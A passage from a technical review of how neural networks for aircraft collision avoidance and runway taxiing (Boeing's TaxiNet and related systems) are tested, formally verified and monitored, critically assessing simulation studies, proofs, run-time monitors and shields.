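|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 (same result for each) | 50 | 48 | 2 |
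| 1 | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Proofs took about 0.1 seconds on average and counterexamples less than 0.4. All 600 queries together needed about a minute.

The paper does not give units for ε here either. If the inputs were scaled to lie between −1 and 1, as is common, the sets around a safe case and a collision case would always overlap at ε = 1.5, so the network could not give a low probability throughout one and a high probability throughout the other. The inputs must therefore have a wider range and are probably in physical units. If positions are in metres, the largest change tested is 1.5 metres, a modest error for satellite positioning.

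In every counterexample, the network stops predicting a collision. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that the new prediction may be correct, because a larger change can mean the vehicles no longer collide. This is plausible at ε = 1.5, but less so for the two cases that already failed at 0.05, which may have been close to the threshold. Running the counterexamples through Boeing's simulator would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports no such test.

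The same reasoning casts doubt on the perfect result for the safe cases. If a small change in a vehicle's speed turns a near miss into a collision, the network should change its answer, and a proof of robustness would show that it doesn't. The threshold of 0.75 also makes the safe cases easier to prove than a threshold of 0.5 would, and the collision cases harder. That choice should be justified, since an unnecessary second approach wastes time and fuel, while a missed collision may kill people.

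Sensors rarely all fail at once, so Kouvaros and colleagues also changed one input at a time, by up to 1, in 50 collision cases. Changing the vehicle's speed produced counterexamples in three cases, and changing any other input produced one. They explain the speed result similarly, saying that a slower vehicle may arrive too late to collide.

A difference of two cases out of 50 is too small to establish that speed is the weakest input. Equal changes to position and speed also aren't comparable. If the units are metres and metres per second, an error of 1 in position stays at one metre, while an error of 1 in speed shifts the vehicle's predicted position by 30 metres after half a minute. An engineer would need a separate ε for each input, based on the accuracy of its sensor.

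### Why the image network took so much longer

The recogniser has about 400 times as many units and 24,000 times as many inputs as the landing network, mostly because of the size of its images. The landing network has more weights, about 17,800, so the number of weights does not explain the difference in computing time.

Networks with more units generally need more switches, but a unit that stays on or off across the whole input range needs none. At a tiny ε most sums hardly change, so most units stay fixed, which probably explains why Venus could settle all 20 images at 0.0001. A larger ε leaves more units undecided. Dividing the input ranges helps when there are eight inputs, because halving each range gives only 256 parts, but halving the range of every pixel value would give 2 to the power of 195,075 parts.

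Newer tools would probably settle some of the 22 queries that timed out. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses mixed integer programs, but only for smaller networks. Faster tools would not improve the property being verified, though. The sets in this study let every pixel vary independently by an imperceptible amount, whereas a change of light affects all the pixels together. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest further work on changes in contrast and saturation, and on rotations of the image. Imperial and Boeing continued to work on landing cameras, and Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) analysed networks that label the parts of an image so that the aircraft can estimate its position and orientation. Later work on runway detectors, which output boxes or keypoints, also needs properties suited to those outputs.

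### A learned system in flight

In 2021, Boeing also flew a learned collision-avoidance system on a Cessna 208 Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the system, which plans a horizontal detour around another aircraft and a return to the original route. This system is separate from the two networks that Venus analysed.

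The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and was trained by reinforcement learning, through trial and error in a simple simulation. It earned 100 points for avoiding the intruder and returning to its route, lost 10 for missing the route and lost 100 for coming too close (within 1,000 metres during training). Training took 10⁸ seconds of simulated time, or about three years.

Connecting the network directly to the aircraft's controls was unreliable and caused oscillations, so Osipychev and colleagues run it inside the simulation to plan the whole detour in advance. Starting from the current positions, the network chooses a turn and an acceleration, the simulation moves both aircraft forward by one second, and the process repeats. Every 20 seconds of simulated flight produces a waypoint. The full plan has 19 of these plus one waypoint from the original route, and takes less than 60 milliseconds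 to compute. A person or another program can inspect the plan before the existing autopilot follows it.

The simulation limits turns to 3 degrees per second, although the real aircraft can manage 5. Osipychev and colleagues say such margins guarantee that the aircraft can follow the plan, but this doesn't establish that the plan avoids the other aircraft. They assume that there is only one intruder, that it never changes course in response, and that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known perfectly.

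The system avoided the intruder and returned to its route in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the intruder started so close that Osipychev and colleagues consider the conflict unavoidable. The training results suggest a lower success rate in difficult encounters. The average score levelled off at 75 points, which means that between 77 and 88 per cent of runs succeeded if each earned one of the three rewards. The training runs deliberately put the aircraft on conflicting courses, but the score may also have been lower because the network was still trying random variations.

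Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the system needs a separate safety layer. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins Aerospace, describes the one used in the demonstration. A backup planner produced a second plan alongside the network's. A run-time monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the two plans and chose one. The team also tested this setup with an intentionally defective network, which was useful because a good network produces few plans that the monitor should reject.

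The flight showed that the parts worked together on a real aircraft, but Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data to a separate paper, so their 98 per cent figure comes only from simulation. They report no formal proof about the network. A proof about a complete plan would have to cover 380 successive decisions and the simulated motion between them.

Cofer summarises a later formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. When the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns the ownship away. But when an intruder is approaching and already at the minimum permitted distance, the network may fail to turn the ownship away. A monitor could reject such a plan, but at that distance the backup planner would have very little room for a safe alternative.

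## Testing TaxiNet, a network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line

Boeing also built TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway or taxiway. It was a test case for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Each image affects the steering, which affects the next image, so checking the network on and around single images cannot establish that the aircraft stays near the line. Most of the early evidence about TaxiNet therefore comes from complete runs in a flight simulator.

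### From an image to a steering angle

A forward-facing camera on the right wing supplies the images. From each one, the network estimates the crosstrack error and the heading error, and a short conventional program turns the two numbers into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a simple version of this program for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second:

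φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Here p is the estimated crosstrack error in metres, θ the estimated heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. An aircraft 2 metres to one side of the line and parallel to it steers about 1.5 degrees back towards the line.

This program has no other source of position, so a persistent error in the estimates moves the aircraft off the line. The aircraft ends up rolling parallel to the line, at the distance where φ is zero. If the crosstrack estimate is always 1 metre too high, the aircraft settles 1 metre to one side. A constant error of 5 degrees in the heading estimate shifts it by 0.44 × 5 / 0.74, or about 3 metres. Errors that change direction from image to image do less harm because they partly cancel out.

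Researchers have analysed several networks for this task, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues analysed one with 24 layers in *Case Study*. Both take colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer trained a much smaller substitute that verifiers can handle in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). It shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels and has only 32 ReLU units.

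### Searching for failures with VerifAI

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates simulated tests and analyses the failures. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Boeing gave the university researchers a trained network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance where its gaps might be. After a first round of tests, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures are for this copy.

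The researchers described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a range of scenes and how likely each one is. Their program drew six quantities at random:

- the time of day, between 6 am and 6 pm;
- one of six cloud types;
- the amount of rain, which was zero in two-thirds of cases;
- the starting distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres;
- the starting distance from the centre line, up to 8 metres on either side;
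- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off.

For each scene, the X-Plane flight simulator produced the camera images and the aircraft's motion while TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. An aircraft that starts 8 metres off the line violates the 1.5-metre limit immediately, so in these runs the aircraft only had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and then stay there.

VerifAI also scores each run by how far it was from breaking the requirement. Under the original requirement, a run with a largest deviation of 1 metre would score 0.5, and one with a largest deviation of 4 metres would score −2.5. The score separates near misses from serious failures, and a search algorithm can use it to look for worse cases.

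Random sampling was enough to find failures. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway. Fremont and colleagues then plotted the scores against each quantity to group the failures. VerifAI can do this automatically, but with only six quantities they could see the patterns by eye.

Two patterns in the failures were easy to explain. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway from starting points between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it, where another runway crosses and both the centre line and the edge markings disappear.

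At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Brightness alone could not explain this, because TaxiNet performed very well at noon. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared. Since nothing else had changed, this is strong evidence that the shadow caused them.

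They also replayed the failures using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering program.

### Retraining on chosen scenes

Fremont and colleagues used the same Scenic program to generate new training images, without changing the number of images. The Halton network in the table is named after a method that spreads samples evenly instead of drawing them at random.

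| Network | Training images | Requirement met | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's original selection | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread scenes from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Half from around the intersection, 35% from the first 400 metres | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the intersection remained a problem. The specialised network rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centre line. It also did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway.

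Adding training images of a known failure can make a network worse. When Fremont and colleagues continued training the generic network with 20 per cent more images, all from the intersection, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Adding the same number of ordinary images instead raised it to 85 per cent.

With about 4,000 runs per network, the random choice of scenes could shift the success rates by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the improvement over the original is real. The difference between 0.6 and 0.5 per cent is only about four runs. The test scenes came from the same program as most of the new training images, which favours the retrained networks. Their scores are little evidence of how they would perform in conditions that the program leaves out. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 per cent failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that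 TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

### Looking for the worst sequence of images

Random runs can also make a network look better than it is. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer first tested their small network in 400 random runs under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centre line.

They then searched for small changes to the images that would drive the aircraft 10 metres off the line. Once per simulated second, they used the verifier Marabou to search for the change that would push the steering furthest to one side, with no pixel changing by more than δ on a scale from 0 to 1. They used Monte Carlo tree search to try different sequences of left and right pushes.

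At δ = 0.027 the search found no failure, but at 0.028 it drove the aircraft off in 26 steps. At 0.035, pushing constantly to one side did not cause a failure, but the search found that turning the aircraft right and then sharply left did, which would be hard to guess. When Julian and colleagues instead used the strongest of 5,000 random changes at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centre line.

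No real runway would produce exactly these changes, but they exposed a plausible weakness. The aircraft left the taxiway when it crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers shifted the starting point so that it crossed at a dash, the same strategy no longer drove it off the taxiway. The 400 random runs had not revealed this weakness.

### Rules about the network's internal units

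Simulated runs show when a network fails, but an aircraft in operation needs some sign when the network's current estimate is wrong. Kadron and colleagues, including NASA and Boeing researchers, looked for such signs with a tool called Prophecy.

1. Run the network on images whose correct answers are known, 13,885 in this case, and record which units in its later layers are on and which are off.
2. Label each estimate as good or bad. A good crosstrack estimate is within 1 metre of the truth, and a good heading estimate is within 5 degrees.
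3. Fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the units that separates the good estimates from the bad.
4. Turn each path through the tree that leads to only one kind of estimate into a rule.

Prophecy produced 396 rules for good estimates and 418 for bad ones, each based on at least ten images. One rule, which fitted 1,792 images, is that the crosstrack estimate is good if five particular units in a layer of 100 are all off.

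Kadron and colleagues tested the rules on 2,777 other images. They report very good precision for the rules that predict good estimates, and more than 70 per cent for those that predict bad ones. Precision is the share of a rule's predictions that are correct, so up to three in ten warnings could be false alarms. Precision has to be compared with the network's overall accuracy, because if 95 per cent of all estimates were good, a rule that predicted good estimates with 95 per cent precision would add nothing. Precision also does not measure how many of the bad estimates the rules catch, and a monitor must catch most of them.

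The definition of a good estimate is loose as well. With the steering formula above, constant errors of 1 metre and 5 degrees in the same direction would hold the aircraft about 4 metres off the line, well outside Boeing's limit.

Kadron and colleagues could not prove any of these rules for Boeing's network, because Marabou could not handle the network's type of unit. To obtain proofs for the small network, they took sequences of consecutive images that fitted the same rule. For each sequence, they formed the set of all images whose pixels lie between the lowest and highest values in the sequence. For 33 of 111 such sequences, Marabou proved that the crosstrack estimate stays within 10 metres for every image in the set that fits the rule.

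This property is very weak because it limits the estimate, not the estimate's error. A network that always reported zero would satisfy it. Kadron and colleagues chose it because nobody knows the true position for the artificial images in between, so they couldn't measure the error.

### Mapping the safe conditions with SYSAI

Simulating a taxi run along the whole runway takes about three minutes, so 4,000 runs would take 200 hours one after another. SYSAI, a statistical tool from NASA researchers, is designed to extract more information from fewer runs. It fits a model that uses the starting conditions to predict the aircraft's largest deviation from the centre line. It then chooses the runs that would improve the model most, particularly those near the boundary between success and failure.

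In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu used it to vary the starting position and heading. Almost no runs succeeded when the permitted deviation was 30 feet, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50. For further analysis they used 40 feet (about 12 metres), which is eight times Boeing's limit. A run that counted as successful in this study could therefore be a bad failure in the VerifAI study.

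Even with this generous limit, performance was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) reports a similar drop after 2 pm. It explains that the network was trained only on images from 9 am and that the aircraft's shadow caused errors. This agrees with the VerifAI result, but both studies used the X-Plane simulator, so they do not establish that real shadows have the same effect.

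He and Schumann also compared two networks with different weaknesses. The first had a small bias on one side of the centre line, while the second made large errors far out on the other side. Both worked satisfactorily in complete runs because the steering program compensated for much of the error. The researchers then covered part of the image with a black square to imitate dirt on the lens. The first network performed better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places, while the second was less sensitive to its position. In the earlier study, the most dangerous places were near the horizon and near the front wheel.

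### Monitors and a trusted fallback

If developers cannot remove every fault from a network, they can try to stop its errors from reaching the aircraft's controls. In run-time assurance, a monitor switches to a trusted fallback when it detects a problem.

Collins Aerospace and three partners built a demonstration for the DARPA programme, using Boeing's taxiing platform. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the crosstrack error without the network:

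- The satellite monitor adds up the velocity measured by GPS and is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centre line with conventional edge detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the satellite monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and is used only when both others are unavailable.

A fourth monitor checks whether the current images resemble the training data, which helps the system determine when the network can resume after an intervention.

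The fallback is to brake rather than to steer by another method. The system uses the chosen estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop. It then issues one of three commands, NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, based on the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping point. Slowing down first shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and issues the commands, along with a proof that the software is correct.

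The team deliberately tested the arrangement with badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The presentation gives no rates for missed errors or unnecessary stops, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

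These monitors can probably be simpler than the network, because they only need to check that the aircraft will stay on the runway, which requires less accuracy than following the line to within 1.5 metres. But a monitor that adds up velocities also adds up their errors, so a constant sideways error of 0.05 metres per second grows to 9 metres in three minutes. The vision monitor could correct this, but missing paint at an intersection might make both it and the network fail.

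He and Schumann proposed a monitor with 28 rules, based partly on the SYSAI results. One permits operation only between 9 am and 2:30 pm, and another switches to the second network when dirt covers a dangerous part of the image. If neither network is suitable, the system uses a conventional fallback. But several rules rely on the network's own estimates. For example, one rule forbids the aircraft from staying near the right edge and pointing further right for longer than a set time, such as 10 seconds. This rule cannot help if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line. Ten seconds is also a long time, since an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with a heading error of 10 degrees moves almost 9 metres sideways in that time. He and Schumann describe the design but do not report how many failures it prevents.

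Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, trained a monitor on data from 500 simulations. The monitor is a decision tree that predicts whether the aircraft will soon stray more than 2.5 metres from the centre line. If it predicts that the aircraft will, it hands control to a simple program that stands in for a human pilot. The first version used only the weather, the time and the starting position, and it raised alarms mostly on clear afternoons.

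Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway near the markings 1,000 feet along it, where a long band of black skid marks covers the centre line. Torfah and colleagues added information about skid marks, and the second version handed over control after ten time steps on the band and took it back afterwards. A real system would need a reliable way to detect the marks and a pilot who could take over in time.

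### How much the simulations support

The skid marks show how easily a test program can miss a fault. Fremont and colleagues originally included a tyre mark in their scenes, but removed it because it hardly affected TaxiNet. A single mark was apparently harmless, but a long band covering the line caused a fault. Simulation found both this fault and the one caused by shadows, and the researchers could confirm each cause by changing one thing at a time. But such tests can only find faults in conditions that someone has thought to include.

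The measured rates also depend on how often each condition appears in the tests. Aircraft rarely start taxiing 8 metres off the centre line and pointing 30 degrees away from it, so the 9.1 per cent of runs that left the runway does not estimate the rate in normal operation. To estimate that rate, an applicant would need to test with starting positions, weather and times of day that match real use.

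Simulating enough runs to demonstrate a low failure rate may be practical. If the applicant classed leaving the runway as a major failure, the limit would be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 36 million runs of 30 seconds. A thousand simulators could finish these in about two weeks. The result would still apply only to simulated aircraft and images.

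X-Plane's images differ from reality in ways that could create faults or hide them. Its shadows may be sharper than those a real camera records. On the other hand, Fremont and colleagues noticed that the simulator seemed to show no rain below a setting of about 25 per cent, so their tests included no light rain. Julian and colleagues suggest using a real aircraft to check how accurate the simulator is.

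Boeing (2025) has since tested automatic taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, with the pilots largely keeping their hands off the controls. Boeing did not report tracking errors or whether the system used a neural network, so the test does not show whether TaxiNet's errors in simulation match its errors on a real runway. Researchers could check this directly by recording images on a real taxi run, recreating the same positions, light and weather in X-Plane, and comparing the network's errors on the two sets.

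## Proving that TaxiNet keeps the aircraft on the taxiway

A closed-loop proof would cover every starting position in a given range, whereas simulated taxi runs cover only the positions someone tried. The proof has to account for every image the camera could record in a given state, such as when the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centre line and pointing 5 degrees to the right. No formula describes that set of images, because it depends on the light, the condition of the paint and where the dashes of the centre line fall. A verifier therefore needs a model of the images before it can prove anything about the aircraft's path.

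### An image generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer trained a second neural network to produce the images. They used the small version of TaxiNet, which takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, and recorded 10,000 images in the X-Plane simulator along 200 metres of one runway. The aircraft was up to 11 metres from the centre line and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it.

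Their image generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from recorded ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. Both also receive the crosstrack and heading errors, so the generator learns how the runway looks from each state. The generator also takes two random numbers, called latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a dash is in view.

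Most verifiers cannot handle this type of generator, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to copy it. They also tried training such a network directly as a GAN, but it produced only images of the gaps between dashes. A proof using that generator would not have covered images with dashes, and no one could have detected the omission from the proof alone.

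Connecting the generator's output to TaxiNet's input gives a single ReLU network whose four inputs are the crosstrack error, the heading error and the two latent variables. The 128 pixels become an internal layer. The combined network has few enough inputs that the methods developed for collision-avoidance networks apply to it.

### The proof, cell by cell

Sydney Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle that can result from any state in the cell and any permitted values of the latent variables. The equations of motion then show which cells the aircraft can reach next. If p is the crosstrack error, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle, then after a time Δt

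p′ = p + vΔt sin θ and θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the taxi speed, 5 metres per second, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres.

If the aircraft is in the cell with p from 4.98 to 5.16 metres and θ from 0 to 0.47 degrees, and the steering angle there is between −4.5 and −3.5 degrees, then one second later p′ is between 4.98 and 5.20 metres and θ′ is between −4.5 and −3.0 degrees. This box touches eight cells, and all eight count as reachable, as in the VerticalCAS analysis.

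The first result is that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway never leaves it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centre line. The proof is inconclusive for cells near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards, and some of these are certainly unsafe. An aircraft 9.5 metres from the centre line and pointing 20 degrees outwards crosses the edge in about a third of a second, too soon for TaxiNet's steering program to turn it even with perfect estimates.

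The second result covers aircraft that start anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees. The reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre line and stops changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays there. The result does not guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway before then. One that starts at the edge, pointing 10 degrees outwards, would go about 0.4 metres over it before turning back. The runway edge is also a much looser limit than the 1.5 metres Boeing required.

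The range of latent values in the proof needs more justification. The researchers trained the generator on values from −1 to 1, but the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8. They narrowed the range after their first verification results showed that the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. They report that this hardly affected how well the generator matched the recorded images. But it removed 36 per cent of the possible latent values, and an authority would want evidence that none of the discarded images resembled something a camera could record.

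### Errors that accumulate between steps

The cell method overestimates how far the aircraft can stray. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line with a heading error θ between 0 and 1 degree, and the estimates are perfect. The steering program turns the wheel by −0.44θ, so after one second the heading error is about 0.56θ, or between 0 and 0.56 degrees. The cell method bounds the steering separately, at −0.44 to 0 degrees, and adds this to the original heading error. This gives a range from −0.44 to 1 degree, which is wider than the original range. The upper limit is too high because the method combines a heading error of 1 degree with the steering for a heading error of 0.

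Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) reduce this error by composition and unrolling. Composition joins the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one function from the current state to the next, which preserves the link between heading and steering. Unrolling repeats that function over several steps and computes bounds for the whole sequence at once, so the link between position and heading is not lost after each step. However, the verifier has to handle a much deeper network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that Cai, Fan and Bak verified the taxiing system but left 38 per cent of the starting states undecided in a harder problem, emergency braking in a car.

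The 2021 proof assumes that the network updates the steering once per second. More frequent updates normally improve control, but they add steps to the analysis, which then accumulates more error. As a result, earlier methods could prove less about a controller that updates more often.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) assumes that the steering changes continuously instead of in separate updates. In each cell, the method replaces the network with a linear formula for the steering angle, plus a margin that covers the difference between the formula and the network. Existing tools for differential equations can then compute the reachable set. The formula must also hold wherever the aircraft might go during the time step. Since this region isn't known in advance, the method estimates it from simulated paths, enlarges it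 and computes the reachable set. If that set goes outside the region, the method enlarges the region and tries again.

The result is a proof only if the margins are large enough. An ordinary verifier can check a margin by trying to prove that the network's output stays within it for every state in the region and all permitted latent values. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found these queries difficult for the leading tools. LinearizeNN, another VNN-COMP benchmark, consists of such queries about the taxiing network. Each query that times out leaves a region where the reachable set might be too small.

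### World models

A world model is a network that learns to predict what a sensor would record in a given situation. Two groups have recently proposed using world models instead of GANs in verification.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent variables. They argue that because these variables have no physical meaning, developers have to choose a wide range for them, which makes the verifier consider images that the camera would never produce. Their generator returns one image for each state. They tested it on a car-braking system and three standard control exercises, but not on taxiing. With the same verifier, the bounds on how clearly a property holds or fails were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

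But one image per state is too few for TaxiNet. The camera image may show a dash or a gap for the same crosstrack and heading errors, depending on how far along the runway the aircraft is. A generator without latent variables could only produce one of them or a blend of the two. Making distance along the runway a third state variable would solve this, but it would greatly increase the number of cells.

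Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables and try to give them a physical meaning. Their model of a car's colour camera has only one latent variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof then covers a range of conditions that an engineer can describe. For taxiing, they compared how well different generators reproduce 1,002 of the images recorded in 2021. The table gives the root mean square pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

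| Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type of GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| ReLU copy used in the 2021 proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

The world models are better on both measures, even though the ReLU copy was trained on a GAN whose training data included the test images. However, the comparison uses only one image per state from each generator, with the latent variables in the middle of their range. World-model training directly rewards small pixel errors, which favours a typical image, while a GAN is supposed to produce a variety of images. A proof covers all of these images, so it matters more whether any of them comes close to the recorded one.

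Akinwande and colleagues have not published a proof for taxiing with these models. For emergency braking with the earlier GAN, they proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells of starting states safe and found failures in the other 3,464. They settled more than half of the safe cells by working backwards from the collision, and only three by unrolling. With a colour world model, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, leaving 1,825 undecided after 550 hours on graphics processors. Each colour image in that system consists of 3,072 numbers, which is 24 times as many as the small TaxiNet receives but far fewer than the 216,000 that the full-size versions receive.

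### A model of the network's mistakes

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid modelling the images. They divide the crosstrack error into five bands and the heading error into three, giving 15 states. Developers run the network on images whose true state they know and count how often it reports each state. These frequencies become probabilities in a model of the aircraft's movement. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method.

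The size of the network does not matter, because the model contains only the network's error rates. But the model draws each step's error independently. If the network misreports 5 per cent of images from one state, the chance of three errors in a row is 1 in 8,000 in the model. If a shadow caused the first error, the next two images will probably contain it too, and three errors could be almost as likely as one. The simulation tests of TaxiNet found failures of this kind, so the calculated probability of failure could be far too low.

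### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield is a run-time monitor that blocks actions it cannot show to be safe. If the aircraft's state were known exactly, developers could work out in advance which of the actions "left", "right" and "straight" are safe in each of the 15 states. But the shield has only the network's estimate of the state.

Scarbro and colleagues therefore use conformal prediction to make the network output a set of possible states. Developers set aside calibration images with known true states. For each image, they compute a score, usually 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state, and sort the scores. With 825 calibration images and a target of 95 per cent, the 785th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the network outputs every state whose score is at or below the threshold. This set contains the true state with a probability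 of at least 95 per cent, as long as the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but its sets are larger.

The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If no action qualifies, the aircraft is stuck and has to stop or hand over to a pilot. In tests with a simulated robot in place of the aircraft, higher targets led to fewer failures but left the robot stuck more often.

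The 95 per cent figure is an average over all images, so the network could still be wrong every time in a rare state near the edge. The calibration images also came from random positions, while a taxiing aircraft's positions depend on its earlier actions. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that this means the 95 per cent figure does not carry over to the safety of an action, and they leave a guarantee for future work.

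Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use the network's earlier reports. Their shield tracks the probability of each state and updates it by Bayes' rule after every report. Because the error rates come from a limited number of images, the shield works with a range for each rate. In an example with two states, the probability of state 1 is initially between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then makes a report that it makes 70 to 90 per cent of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in state 2. The new probability of state 1 lies between

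0.4·0.7 / (0.4·0.7 + 0.6·0.4) = 0.54 and 0.6·0.9 / (0.6·0.9 + 0.4·0.2) = 0.87.

If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it at a required probability of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6.

The shields were tested in 200 runs of 20 steps each. A run failed if the crosstrack or heading error went outside its limits. The table gives each shield's results at the setting with the fewest failures.

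| Source of error rates | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | All reports, one value per error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | All reports, a range per error rate | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Simulated robot | Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Simulated robot | All reports, a range per error rate | 32% | 46% | 22% |

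Using ranges appears to help, although with 200 runs chance could explain part of the difference between 35.5 and 25.5 per cent. The conformal shield fails less often mainly because it stops almost every run. None of the shields is close to safe enough for an aircraft, since even the one that best balances failing and stopping lets a quarter of the runs go outside the limits within 20 steps.

The formal guarantee is weak too. If each permitted action is safe with probability at least β, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps in this model is β^H. With β = 0.95, the highest value tested, this is only 36 per cent over 20 steps. Raising it to 99 per cent would require a β of about 0.9995, and the shield would then probably block nearly every action.

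### Whether the proofs apply to real images

The main objection to proofs that use an image generator is that they apply only to images the generator can produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues trained theirs on a single stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day for later work. If the training images don't include the afternoon shadow that made TaxiNet fail in the VerifAI tests, the generator is unlikely to produce it. The training images also came from the X-Plane simulator, so the generator approximates simulated images, which only approximate those from a real camera.

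Even small differences between generated and real images could matter. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer made an aircraft with the same small network veer 10 metres off the centre line without changing any pixel by more than 0.028, which is less than every average pixel error in the table of generators. This does not contradict the 2021 proof, because the generator presumably could not have produced the altered images. They also used a search to make each change as harmful as possible, and the differences between generated and real images are unlikely to be that harmful. Part of the measured error probably comes from misplaced dashes. Still, a low average pixel error is not enough to show that a proof carries over to real images.

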